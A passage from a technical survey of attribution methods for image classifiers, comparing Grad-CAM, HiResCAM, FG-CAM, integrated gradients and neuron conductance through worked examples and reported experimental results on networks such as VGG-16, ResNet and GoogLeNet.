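In the second case, the gradients cancel and Grad-CAM returns an empty map even though the logit is 4. Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM avoid this but give positive scores to a location that lowered the logit. With a single channel, any method that uses one weight per channel can only rescale the activation map or reverse its sign.

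### HiResCAM's guarantee

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. The logit is then

z = Σ_k Σ_u W(k,u) · a(k,u) + bias,

with a separate weight for every unit. The derivative d(k,u) is simply W(k,u), so the products that HiResCAM adds up are the very terms that make up the logit. A location with a positive score raised the logit by exactly that amount. CAM's head is the special case in which W(k,u) is the same at every location.

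The proof does not extend to VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, or to earlier layers of any network. In these cases, HiResCAM is only the first-order estimate described in the previous section, which can be badly wrong. With any head, though, if the output never depends on a unit, the derivative with respect to that unit is zero, and so is the unit's score.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on models for which each location's true contribution is known. They trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling. Using PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of objects, they measured the distance between each map and the true contributions. For HiResCAM this distance is zero by construction, so the test evaluates only Grad-CAM, whose average distance by class ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03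 for airplanes.

Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. Its overlap with them was 31.8% on the ResNet and 29.4% on the DenseNet, while HiResCAM's was 29.1% and 28.9%. Draelos and Carin then showed crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. Five workers judged each pair without knowing which method had produced which map. They chose Grad-CAM's map more often than HiResCAM's as the smoother one in all 20 classes, as the bigger one in 16, and as the one more focused on the object in 18. For sofas, the workers chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 80% of their answers and HiResCAM's in 13%.

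People thus preferred the map that was less faithful to the network's computation. The map for a network that recognises trains partly by their tracks should include the tracks, but a viewer looking for the train will rate that map lower. Draelos and Carin found the opposite error in chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

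### Maps of regions the network cannot use

The two-location example has a counterpart in a full-sized network. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 locations. They fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows of this layer to the head, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot influence any logit. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

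The test used 100 spliced photographs and 100 AI-generated pictures, each showing two animals of the same species, one of them in the blind strip. Each map's score was the magnitude (the square root of the sum of squares) of its values in the strip, divided by the magnitude of the whole map. A correct map would score 0% and a uniform one 49%. On the spliced photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.7%, XGrad-CAM 23.8%, Grad-CAM++ 28.8% and HiResCAM 0%. The results on the generated pictures were almost the same.

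The same error occurs in two methods that compute channel weights without gradients. Score-CAM, which masks the input image with each channel, scored 19.9% on the photographs, and Ablation-CAM, which sets each channel to zero, scored 21.0%. The error therefore comes from applying one weight to a whole channel, so a better estimate of that weight would not remove it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for untrained networks with one convolutional layer, max-pooling and a linear head. If the lower half is disconnected and there are more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image is not blank, including in the disconnected half. This is unsurprising, because with random weights the sum before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average has to be positive. The theorem does show that Grad-CAM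 fails to blank out the unused half, but the experiment is better evidence about trained networks.

HiResCAM gets a perfect score, giving zero to all nine disconnected rows of units, but after enlargement these rows blank out 61% of the image, when only 24% is invisible to the network. The other blanked-out pixels lie within the receptive fields of the upper five rows and can change the logit. A blank area in a HiResCAM map can therefore show that the head did not use the units there, but the network may still have used the pixels.

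### Why Grad-CAM fails before the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM can be applied to any convolutional layer, and a layer earlier than the last would give a finer map. But Selvaraju and colleagues observed that the maps become much less class-specific towards the shallow layers of a ResNet. In Rebuffi and colleagues' pointing game on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at its best layer, but at most layers it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image. That baseline scores 69.6% on all images and 42.4% on difficult ones, where the object is small and shares the image with another class.

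Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the failure to the averaging. Within one image, Grad-CAM applies the same channel weights at every location, so two locations with the same activations must receive the same score. Suppose a tiger cat sits in front of a striped curtain. An early layer has channels for stripes but none for cats. If its activations on the fur and the curtain are nearly identical, no choice of channel weights can highlight one without the other, for any class. Near the end of the network, some channels respond to cats' heads and not to curtains, so one weight per channel is enough to separate the cat from the curtain.

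Methods that keep a separate gradient for each location do not have this limitation. The derivative for the stripe channel can be large on the cat and small on the curtain, because the layers above process the two places differently. The gradient then provides the class information, even though the activations contain little of it.

As evidence, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer and found that its accuracy generally rose with depth. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that averaging is the cause, since gradients also become noisier towards the image. Their experiment with combined layers is a better test, because Grad-CAM and gradient × activation start from the same gradients and activations. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM scored 86.6% at its best single layer but only 80.6% with the best weighted combination of maps from several layers, while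 gradient × activation rose slightly, from 86.4% to 86.9%. On ResNet-50, though, combining layers did not hurt Grad-CAM (90.5% compared with 90.3%), perhaps because the weights favoured the late layers.

### Finer maps from earlier layers

Jiang and colleagues designed LayerCAM to work at any depth and to combine coarse late maps with fine early ones. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) measured how well it does this and proposed an alternative, FG-CAM, in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*.

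FG-CAM doesn't use the gradient at the early layer at all. It computes Grad-CAM's products w_k · a(k,u) at the last convolutional layer, without adding up the channels. It then passes each unit's score down to the units that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If unit i has the activation x_i and connects to unit j above it with the weight W_ij, its score is

I_i = Σ_j [max(0, W_ij) · x_i / Σ_m max(0, W_mj) · x_m] · I_j,

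where m runs over all the units that feed j. The method repeats this step down to the chosen layer and only then adds up the channels. The rule comes from the decomposition methods, as does Relevance-CAM, which uses such scores to weight the channels of an early layer.

Qiu and colleagues tested the methods on 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, at the outputs of three pooling layers. They kept the half of the pixels with the highest scores, blurred the rest, and recorded the percentage by which the probability of the class fell, counting any rise as zero. A smaller drop is better:

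| Pooling layer | Grid | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | FG-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 14 × 14 | 44.5 | 24.3 | 18.7 |
| Third | 28 × 28 | 72.9 | 27.3 | 19.6 |
| Second | 56 × 56 | 83.8 | 30.8 | 19.7 |

Grad-CAM's maps become almost useless for choosing which pixels to keep, while LayerCAM's deteriorate slowly and FG-CAM's barely change. LayerCAM's weights vary by location, so its slower decline supports Rebuffi and colleagues' account. The share of each map's total score that fell inside the object's bounding box showed a similar pattern. At the second pooling layer, it was 31% for Grad-CAM, 48% for LayerCAM and 51% for FG-CAM.

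When Qiu and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance, the probability fell faster with LayerCAM's ranking than with FG-CAM's at the second and third pooling layers. This result conflicts with their conclusion that FG-CAM is the most faithful of these methods at every depth. FG-CAM's lead in the combined score came entirely from the reverse test, which starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first.

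FG-CAM's stability also comes partly from its design, because all its maps redistribute the same scores from the last convolutional layer. Any error in those scores carries over to the maps at earlier layers. If Grad-CAM assigns importance to a location that the head does not use, FG-CAM passes that importance to units in earlier layers and shows it at higher resolution. LayerCAM's early-layer maps are noisier, but they reflect the derivatives at the layer being explained.

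*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) introduces RefineCAM, which uses the class information in deep maps to clean up the noisy but detailed maps of shallow layers. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) places Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at two ends of a scale. The gradients at a layer form a table with one row per location and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces every row with the average row, while HiResCAM keeps the table as it is. The paper's method keeps only the few strongest patterns in the table, each the product of one spatial map and one list of channel weights.

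They prove that the error of this method in reproducing small changes in the class score has a bound at least as tight as Grad-CAM's. HiResCAM has no error by the same measure. Yet the intermediate method located targets better than both. Its maps put 2.19 times as much of their total score on brain tumours as a uniform map would, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. The strongest pattern holds only 30–35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries), so the method located the tumours better after discarding much of the gradient's information about the score. As with the crowd workers' preferences, a map can show the object more clearly while describing the network less accurately.

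Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also give a rule for when an earlier layer is worth including. A target that covers a fraction ρ of the image occupies about ρ · N cells of a layer with N locations. If that is fewer than about four cells, the map's peak may miss the target however well the method chooses its weights, because the target can fall between cell centres. Four cells are 8% of the image on a 7 × 7 grid and 2% on a 14 × 14 grid. In their experiments, adding a finer layer began to help when the target covered fewer than 3.3 to 4.5 cells of the deepest layer. It raised the pointing-game score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

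## Saturation, and integrating gradients through hidden units

Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and gradient × activation all use the gradient at a single point, the activations that the image produces. If the output is flat around that point, the gradient is close to zero even for units that the output depends on. This is called saturation, and it makes gradient × activation understate a unit's importance, whereas the method overstated it in the earlier max-pooling example.

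Integrated gradients and related methods deal with saturation by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. The obvious path for pixels is a straight line, but there is more than one reasonable path for hidden units, and the scores depend on which one is used.

### An important unit with a gradient of zero

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, illustrate saturation with a network that has one input x and one hidden unit y:

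y = 2x, z = min(y, 1).

When the input x goes from its baseline of 0 to 1, the output z also rises from 0 to 1. The whole change passes through the hidden unit y, so y should score 1. But z reaches its ceiling when y is 1, and at x = 1, y is 2. A small change to y then has no effect on z, so the gradient and gradient × activation are both 0. (The paper prints max, but its numbers are correct only with min.) ReLU networks can easily contain such a ceiling, because min(y, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − y).

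Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network trained on ImageNet. They raised the brightness of thirty random photographs from black to normal. The probability of the top class levelled off in all thirty, in most of them by about 20% of full brightness. Softmax flattens near certainty, which explains part of this, but the logits and the activations of the intermediate layers levelled off too. In a ReLU network without biases or normalization layers, every logit would grow in proportion to the brightness, so the biases or normalization layers must cause the logits to flatten.

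GoogLeNet classified one of their photographs as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, so the classification evidently did not depend on them. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the gradients of important features shrink only after the network has learned those features well, in which case high accuracy would not prevent saturation.

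### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the image with its average on the way there from the baseline. Let x′ be the baseline, and let

x(t) = x′ + t · (x − x′), with t running from 0 to 1.

With a black baseline, x(t) is simply the image at brightness t. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of pixel i as

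IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt,

where the derivative is the one at x(t). In the small example, the slope of z with respect to x is 2 until x reaches 0.5 and 0 from there on. The average slope is 1, the input moved by 1, and the score is 1.

The scores are complete, meaning they add up to f(x) − f(x′). By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path, each requiring one gradient computation.

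Integrated gradients and Ancona and colleagues' exact formula for removing a feature both use an average derivative. The formula changes only that feature and holds the others fixed, while integrated gradients changes all pixels together. A pixel's integrated gradients score is therefore its share of the effect of a joint change, and removing the pixel alone may have a quite different effect.

### Internal influence and conductance

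Leino and colleagues define a unit's internal influence as the average derivative of the output with respect to that unit over a chosen set of inputs. The set may be all images of one class, or the points between a baseline and one image. In the latter case, with aⱼ for the value of unit j and g for the part of the network above its layer,

Infⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂aⱼ dt.

For the unit y, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its influence is 0.5. This is an average sensitivity and does not account for how much the unit's value changed.

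Conductance does, by splitting up integrated gradients according to the units that the effect of each pixel passes through. Dhamdhere and colleagues define it as

Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂aⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ dt.

The product of the two derivatives is the part of pixel i's effect that passes through unit j. In the example, y changes twice as fast as x, so the product is 2 · 1 over the first half of the path and 2 · 0 over the second.

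| Method | Calculation for y | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 · 2 | 0 |
| Internal influence | ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 | 0.5 |
| Conductance | ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 | 1 |

A unit's influence can also have the opposite sign to its contribution. Suppose a hidden unit computes y = −x and the network outputs y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The influence of y is +1 and its conductance is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this a flaw in internal influence, because y is the only unit in its layer and its score should match the output.

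Leino and colleagues disagree with the premise because they think influence measures sensitivity, not contribution, and see no reason for sensitivities to add up to anything. This seems right, since raising y does raise the output, as the +1 indicates, and the score misleads only someone who reads it as a contribution.

### Why conductances add up, and how to compute them

To prove that conductance is complete, add up the conductances of all units in the layer and move the sum over units inside the integral:

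Σⱼ Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [Σⱼ ∂g/∂aⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ] dt.

Pixel i can affect the output only through the units of this layer, so by the chain rule the bracket equals ∂f/∂xᵢ. The right-hand side is then the sum of the integrated gradients, which is f(x) − f(x′). The proof requires every route from the image to the output to pass through the layer. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past groups of layers, so the chosen layer must be at a point where the routes have rejoined.

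Computing conductance from its definition is slow, because it needs the derivative of every unit with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found that the pixels drop out of the formula. First move the sum over pixels inside the integral:

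Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂aⱼ · [Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ] dt.

As t increases, pixel i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the bracket is then the rate at which the unit itself changes, daⱼ/dt, and

Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂aⱼ · (daⱼ/dt) dt.

This is a path integral over the layer's own activations. As the image brightens, it multiplies each small change in the unit's value by the derivative at that moment and adds up the products. With n steps, the sum used in practice is

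Condⱼ ≈ Σₛ ∂g/∂aⱼ · [aⱼ(s/n) − aⱼ((s − 1)/n)], for s = 1 to n,

where aⱼ(t) is the unit's value for the input x(t), and the derivative is the one at t = s/n. One forward and one backward pass per step supply the terms for all units in the layer. In the small example, 5 steps give y a score of 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. On a real network, comparing the layer's total with the change in the output shows whether the number of steps was large enough.

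Shrikumar and colleagues call this method neuron integrated gradients. The name is ambiguous, because *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the integrated gradients of a unit's activation with respect to the pixels.

The faster formula no longer shows how much each pixel contributed through a unit. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, recover this information for a patch of the image. At each point on the path, they move only the patch's pixels one step further, record how much each unit changes, and multiply by the derivative as before. They tried this on a photograph of two traffic lights, which ResNet-152 classified with a confidence of 0.98. Removing the 1% of a convolutional layer's units that ranked highest for the right-hand light raised the confidence to 0.996 and shifted the pixel scores to the left-hand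 light. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance lowered the confidence only to 0.94 and scattered the pixel scores. In this one photograph, the network could use either light to classify the image, and neither ranking found units that were necessary for the classification.

### A curved path or a straight one

As the image brightens along a straight line from x′ to x, the activations of a hidden layer usually follow a curve, because some units turn on earlier than others. Conductance integrates along this curve. A simpler method treats the layer's activations as the input of g and applies integrated gradients along the straight line from h(x′) to h(x). Each unit's score is its total change in activation times the average derivative of g with respect to that activation along the line. Both methods are complete, since their paths start and end at the same activations, but they can divide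 the total very differently among the units.

Take two units and an output F = y₁ · y₂, where

y₁ = x and y₂ = 2 · max(x − 0.5, 0),

with x going from 0 to 1. Both units and the output go from 0 to 1. On the straight line the two units always have equal values. The derivative with respect to each is the value of the other, which averages 0.5, so both score 0.5. On the curved path, y₁ rises alone until x reaches 0.5, and the output stays at zero because y₂ does. Only the second half counts:

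y₁: ∫ y₂ dy₁ = ∫ 2(x − 0.5) dx = 0.25
y₂: ∫ y₁ dy₂ = ∫ x · 2 dx = 0.75,

with both integrals over x running from 0.5 to 1. The late unit scores more because its partner is already large when it turns on.

The straight line can run through activations that the lower layers never produce. At its quarter point both units equal 0.25, but the network always gives y₁ = 0.625 when y₂ = 0.25. Conductance avoids this problem, but its scores depend on the order in which the lower layers turn the units on, so it does not explain g alone. Two networks with the same g, and the same activations for both the image and the baseline, can have different conductances.

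Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a unit's activation can rise and fall again along the path. Suppose y₁ rises to 0.5 and then falls back to 0 while y₂ turns on as before. Because y₁ ends at 0, gradient × activation and the straight line both give it 0, and ablating it would change nothing, but its conductance is −0.25. A unit can therefore have nonzero conductance without being active on the image.

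In the published version of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) argue for the curved path on grounds of consistency. If one group of units depends only on one group of pixels, they require the units' scores to add up to the integrated gradients of those pixels. Let the output be x₁ · x₂, with the units y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, and let both inputs go from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. Conductance gives each unit 0.5 too, but the straight line gives y₁ one third and y₂ two thirds. (The paper prints two thirds for y₁, which breaks the requirement just as well.)

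The argument will persuade only those who already accept integrated gradients for pixels. It is also weak for late convolutional layers, where receptive fields overlap so much that the units do not divide into separate groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues do not claim that only their path satisfies the requirement.

### What to use as the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's score is near zero, and they use a black image for object recognition. The attributions then add up to nearly the whole output. A logit may not be near zero for a black image, so its attributions add up only to the difference between its values for the input and the baseline.

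With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the body of a blackbird receives no score, however much it helped the network recognise the bird. The problem partly carries over to hidden units, because a unit whose whole receptive field is black does not change value while the rest of the image brightens, and so has zero conductance. This can affect many units on the bird's body in the first block of VGG-16, where receptive fields are tiny, but almost none in the last block, where they cover most of the image.

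Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies, including blurred or noisy baselines, the average of a black and a white baseline, and the average over many training images. With random baselines, the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Users should state their baseline, because it determines which change the scores explain.

The choice of baseline is even less obvious inside the network. A black image does not switch all units off, because the biases still produce activations. A unit's conductance therefore measures its effect relative to its activation on the black image, which isn't directly comparable with the effect of setting the unit to zero. The straight-line method allows any baseline activations, but Lucas and colleagues ask which activations would mean that a feature is absent, and there is no agreed answer.

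Leino and colleagues object more generally that a network behaves unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, and that the definition of integrated gradients allows the path to pass through such inputs. This objection is serious for GoogLeNet because it saturates early. If the probability has levelled off by 20% brightness, most of the total that the scores divide up comes from images darker than almost any ordinary photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of these dark images partly on visual grounds, since gradients at these images highlight the camera more clearly than gradients at the original photograph.

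### Removing one channel at a time

In a 2018 preprint, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of ablation. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten highest-scoring channels in GoogLeNet for each method, switched these channels off one at a time, and recorded how far the logit of the top class fell. The correlation between the scores and the drops in the logit was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone.

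They consider gradient × activation's lead an artefact of the test. Switching off one channel while the others stay as they are amounts to taking a large gradient step at the image, and gradient × activation estimates the result of exactly that step. Two toy outputs make the point concrete. In both, two units rise together from 0 to 1:

| Output | Fall when either unit is removed | Gradient × activation, each | Conductance, each |
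|---|---|---|---|
| min(y₁ + y₂, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y₁ · y₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the top row each unit can replace the other, so removing one has no effect, although removing both would reduce the output to zero. In the bottom row the output needs both units, so removing either one lowers it by the full point, and the two falls add up to twice the output. Gradient × activation matches single ablation in both cases, and conductance matches it in neither. "Artefact" is too dismissive a word, though, because single ablation is the right test for someone who wants to know what would happen to this decision without this one channel. For that question, gradient × activation is a better guide than conductance and takes less computation.

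The preprint also reports how many channels had to be removed before GoogLeNet's prediction changed. When channels were removed in order of conductance, this took an average of 3.7 out of 5,484, and more than ten for only 3 of the 100 images. Removing the ten channels with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues did not report this test for gradient × activation, the strongest competitor in the other test. On a small convolutional network that classified the sentiment of text, internal influence correlated negatively with ablation (−0.43) because it leaves out the word values, which were mostly negative.

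### Finding the units behind a class

The published version of 2019 omits these ablation results. Its main evidence is a selection test, whose figures for images are the same as in the preprint. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, for example five breeds of dog or five kinds of boat. For each set they used about 30 images per class to find the channels with the highest scores, trained a simple linear classifier on just those channels, and tested it on about 20 further images per class. The table gives its accuracy in percent over all four sets:

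| Channels chosen by | 5 channels | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance is clearly ahead with five channels, where it leads gradient × activation by 12 points, but that lead shrinks to about 3 points with twenty. Conductance also did best in a similar test on text, which was added in the published version. These results show that high-conductance channels help distinguish the classes. They are weaker evidence about how GoogLeNet itself classified any one image, because a channel can carry class information that the later layers hardly use.

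Leino and colleagues kept the network's own upper layers in their test. They worked on the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and averaged each unit's influence over images of one class. They then kept the units with the strongest positive and negative influence, set the rest to zero, and used the reduced network only to decide whether an image belonged to the class. They call such a network an expert. For comparison, they built experts from the most active units. Recall is the share of the class's images that a network recognises:

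| Class | Full network | Expert, by influence | Expert, by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best influence-based experts used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% were enough to match the full network. Experts built from the most active units needed at least half. Leino and colleagues picked the number of units that gave the best recall, which inflates the results for both kinds of expert. No network, including the full one, produced a false positive, so the test probably contained few images that were easy to confuse with the class. But both kinds of expert had these advantages, and the gap between them is still wide. Internal influence is therefore good at finding units that matter for a class, even though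 it can get the size and sign of a unit's contribution wrong on a single image.

Lundstrom and colleagues later ranked the units in an early convolutional block of ResNet-152 by their average conductance over the training images. Removing the highest-ranked units first lowered the network's accuracy much faster than removing units at random, and removing the lowest-ranked first generally preserved accuracy better than random removal. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (2019) uses the conductance of channels to predict whether a convolutional network's answer is correct.

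### Removing many units together

Completeness guarantees the total of the scores for a whole layer, but not for smaller groups of units. Shrikumar and colleagues tested such groups on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In each of its two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of units whose activations differed most from their baseline values for a black image, and reset those units to baseline. They measured the error as the average gap between the actual change in the output and the change predicted by the units' scores.

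They also tested DeepLIFT, an earlier method by Shrikumar and Kundaje. It uses fixed rules to pass differences from a baseline back through the layers and needs no integral.

| Method | Error, layer 1 | Error, layer 2 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
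| DeepLIFT, one rule for all layers | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

DeepLIFT with its default rules had the lowest error in both layers and ran far faster, although Shrikumar and colleagues note that better batching would speed up conductance. Multiplying the gradient at the image by each unit's change from the baseline did as well as conductance, so integrating brought no benefit on this network. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same elsewhere, because the simple product fails under saturation, and results from one small network can't show how often that happens.

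All of these scores did less well in a test on larger networks. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) repeatedly switched off a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50. They tried to predict the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit by adding up the filters' scores. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations with the results on this network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Scores measured by removing each filter on its own reached a correlation of 0.34. COAR, the paper's own method, reached 0.65 by fitting its scores to the outcomes of 100,000 random removals.

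The comparison puts conductance at a disadvantage because COAR learned from the same kind of removal that the test used. Conductances also add up only within one layer, so a sum over filters from many layers counts the same change in the output repeatedly. The 0.34 is more informative because it comes from the exact effect of removing each filter on its own. These exact effects predict joint removals poorly, so gradient × activation's 0.92 on single channels does not justify adding up its scores for large groups.

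### Integrated versions of Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM inherits saturation from its gradients, and two methods apply integration to it. Integrated Grad-CAM, by Sattarzadeh and colleagues, computes a Grad-CAM map at each point between the baseline and the image, using the activations' change since the baseline, and averages the maps. RSI-Grad-CAM, by Lucas and colleagues, produces a single map but replaces the average gradient in each channel's weight with

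w_k = (1/N) Σᵤ ∫ d(k,u) da(k,u),

with the same symbols as in Grad-CAM's formula, except that the derivative d(k,u) and the activation a(k,u) now change along the path. The integral is the unit's conductance, so w_k is the average conductance of the channel's units. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM.

Lucas and colleagues compared the three methods on VGG-19 with 12,525 ImageNet photographs. When the network's predicted probability was close to 1, Grad-CAM's raw maps were so close to zero that some stayed dark even after rescaling. The integrated maps did not have this problem. RSI-Grad-CAM also placed more of its total score inside the object's bounding box than Grad-CAM in the last two blocks, while Integrated Grad-CAM did comparably well only in the last block. But when the researchers multiplied the photographs by the maps and measured how much of the class's probability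 remained, Grad-CAM did best in the last block.

The maps are dark partly because these experiments explain probabilities rather than logits. Grad-CAM's original definition uses logits and avoids this problem, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore unclear from their results how much integration helps against saturation inside the network.

RSI-Grad-CAM also has a flaw that Grad-CAM lacks. Suppose we double a channel's activations and halve the weights the next layer applies to them. The network's outputs stay the same, and so does Grad-CAM's map, because the gradients halve as the activations double. The channel's conductance also stays the same, but RSI-Grad-CAM multiplies it by the doubled activations, so the channel counts twice as much in the map.

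Integration also does not fix the problem of using one weight for a whole channel. In the earlier example with activations (4, 4) and a head that ignores the second location, the units' conductances from a baseline of zero are (4, 0). RSI-Grad-CAM averages them to 2, multiplies by the activations and returns (8, 8), which again gives half the credit to a location with no effect. Summing the conductances at each location, without averaging over the channel, keeps the correct (4, 0).

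## Noisy gradients: where the noise comes from and what smoothing does

Saturation makes gradients too small. Gradients can also change erratically from one point to the next, which makes the attribution map look like static with a faint object in it. This happens most at the pixels and in the early layers.

A function of one variable shows how this can happen. The graph of f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x. But its derivative, 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11, and two inputs 0.003 apart can have derivatives of opposite sign. Each derivative correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in x, but for a change of 0.1, the line's slope of 1 gives a far better estimate of how much f changes.

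A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions. Within a region, no ReLU switches on or off, so the network is linear and its gradient is constant, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes for ResNet-101. When an image crosses into the next region, a ReLU switches and the gradient jumps.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied these jumps in untrained networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative is a sum over the units that are on, and moving to the next input changes only a few terms, so the derivative drifts like a random walk. With 24 layers, the derivatives at neighbouring inputs were so weakly correlated that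 they looked like white noise, a series of unrelated random numbers.

Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by counting paths from a unit to the output. Each path passes through one unit in each layer and is active if all its ReLUs are on. The derivative is the sum, over all active paths, of the product of the weights along each path. In an untrained network the weights are random and average zero, so different paths are uncorrelated, and the gradients at two inputs are correlated only to the extent that the inputs share active paths. The proof assumes that each input turns on half the units in a layer and that a quarter are on for both. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so each layer halves the share of common paths, and after L layers the correlation is (1/2)^L.

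Skip connections in a residual network add a block's input unchanged to its output, which gives the gradient a path around the ReLUs. At each block, the skip connection contributes 1 to both the variance and the covariance of the gradients, while the path through the ReLUs contributes 1 to the variance and 1/2 to the covariance. The correlation is therefore multiplied by (1 + 1/2) / (1 + 1) = 3/4 at each block.

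Most residual networks also use batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each channel to mean zero and variance one over a batch of training images. Each block then adds a fixed amount of variance to a growing total, so later blocks change the signal less and less, and the correlation falls much more slowly. In the table, β scales each block's output before the network adds it to the skip connection.

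| Network | Correlation after L layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1/2)^L | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no batch normalization | (3/4)^L | below 10⁻¹² |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | about 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.7 |

L is the number of layers between the unit and the output, so gradients are most stable at late layers, where L is small. VGG-16 has two ReLU layers between the last convolutional layer and the logits, and fifteen between the pixels and the logits. The rule for plain networks gives a gradient correlation of 0.25 at the last convolutional layer and 0.00003 at the pixels.

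These figures describe two unrelated images, whereas two nearly identical images activate mostly the same units. If 95% of the units active for one image are also active for the other, the same counting argument gives 0.90 after two layers and 0.46 after fifteen. VGG-16 also lacks batch normalization. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in plain networks without it, the share of units that both inputs activate rises with depth, which slows the decay. Their proof covers only untrained, fully connected networks, and they expect shattering to decrease during training. In convolutional networks with up to 50 layers, they found that similarities between gradients for different CIFAR-10 photographs faded quickly with depth in plain networks but remained visible in residual ones.

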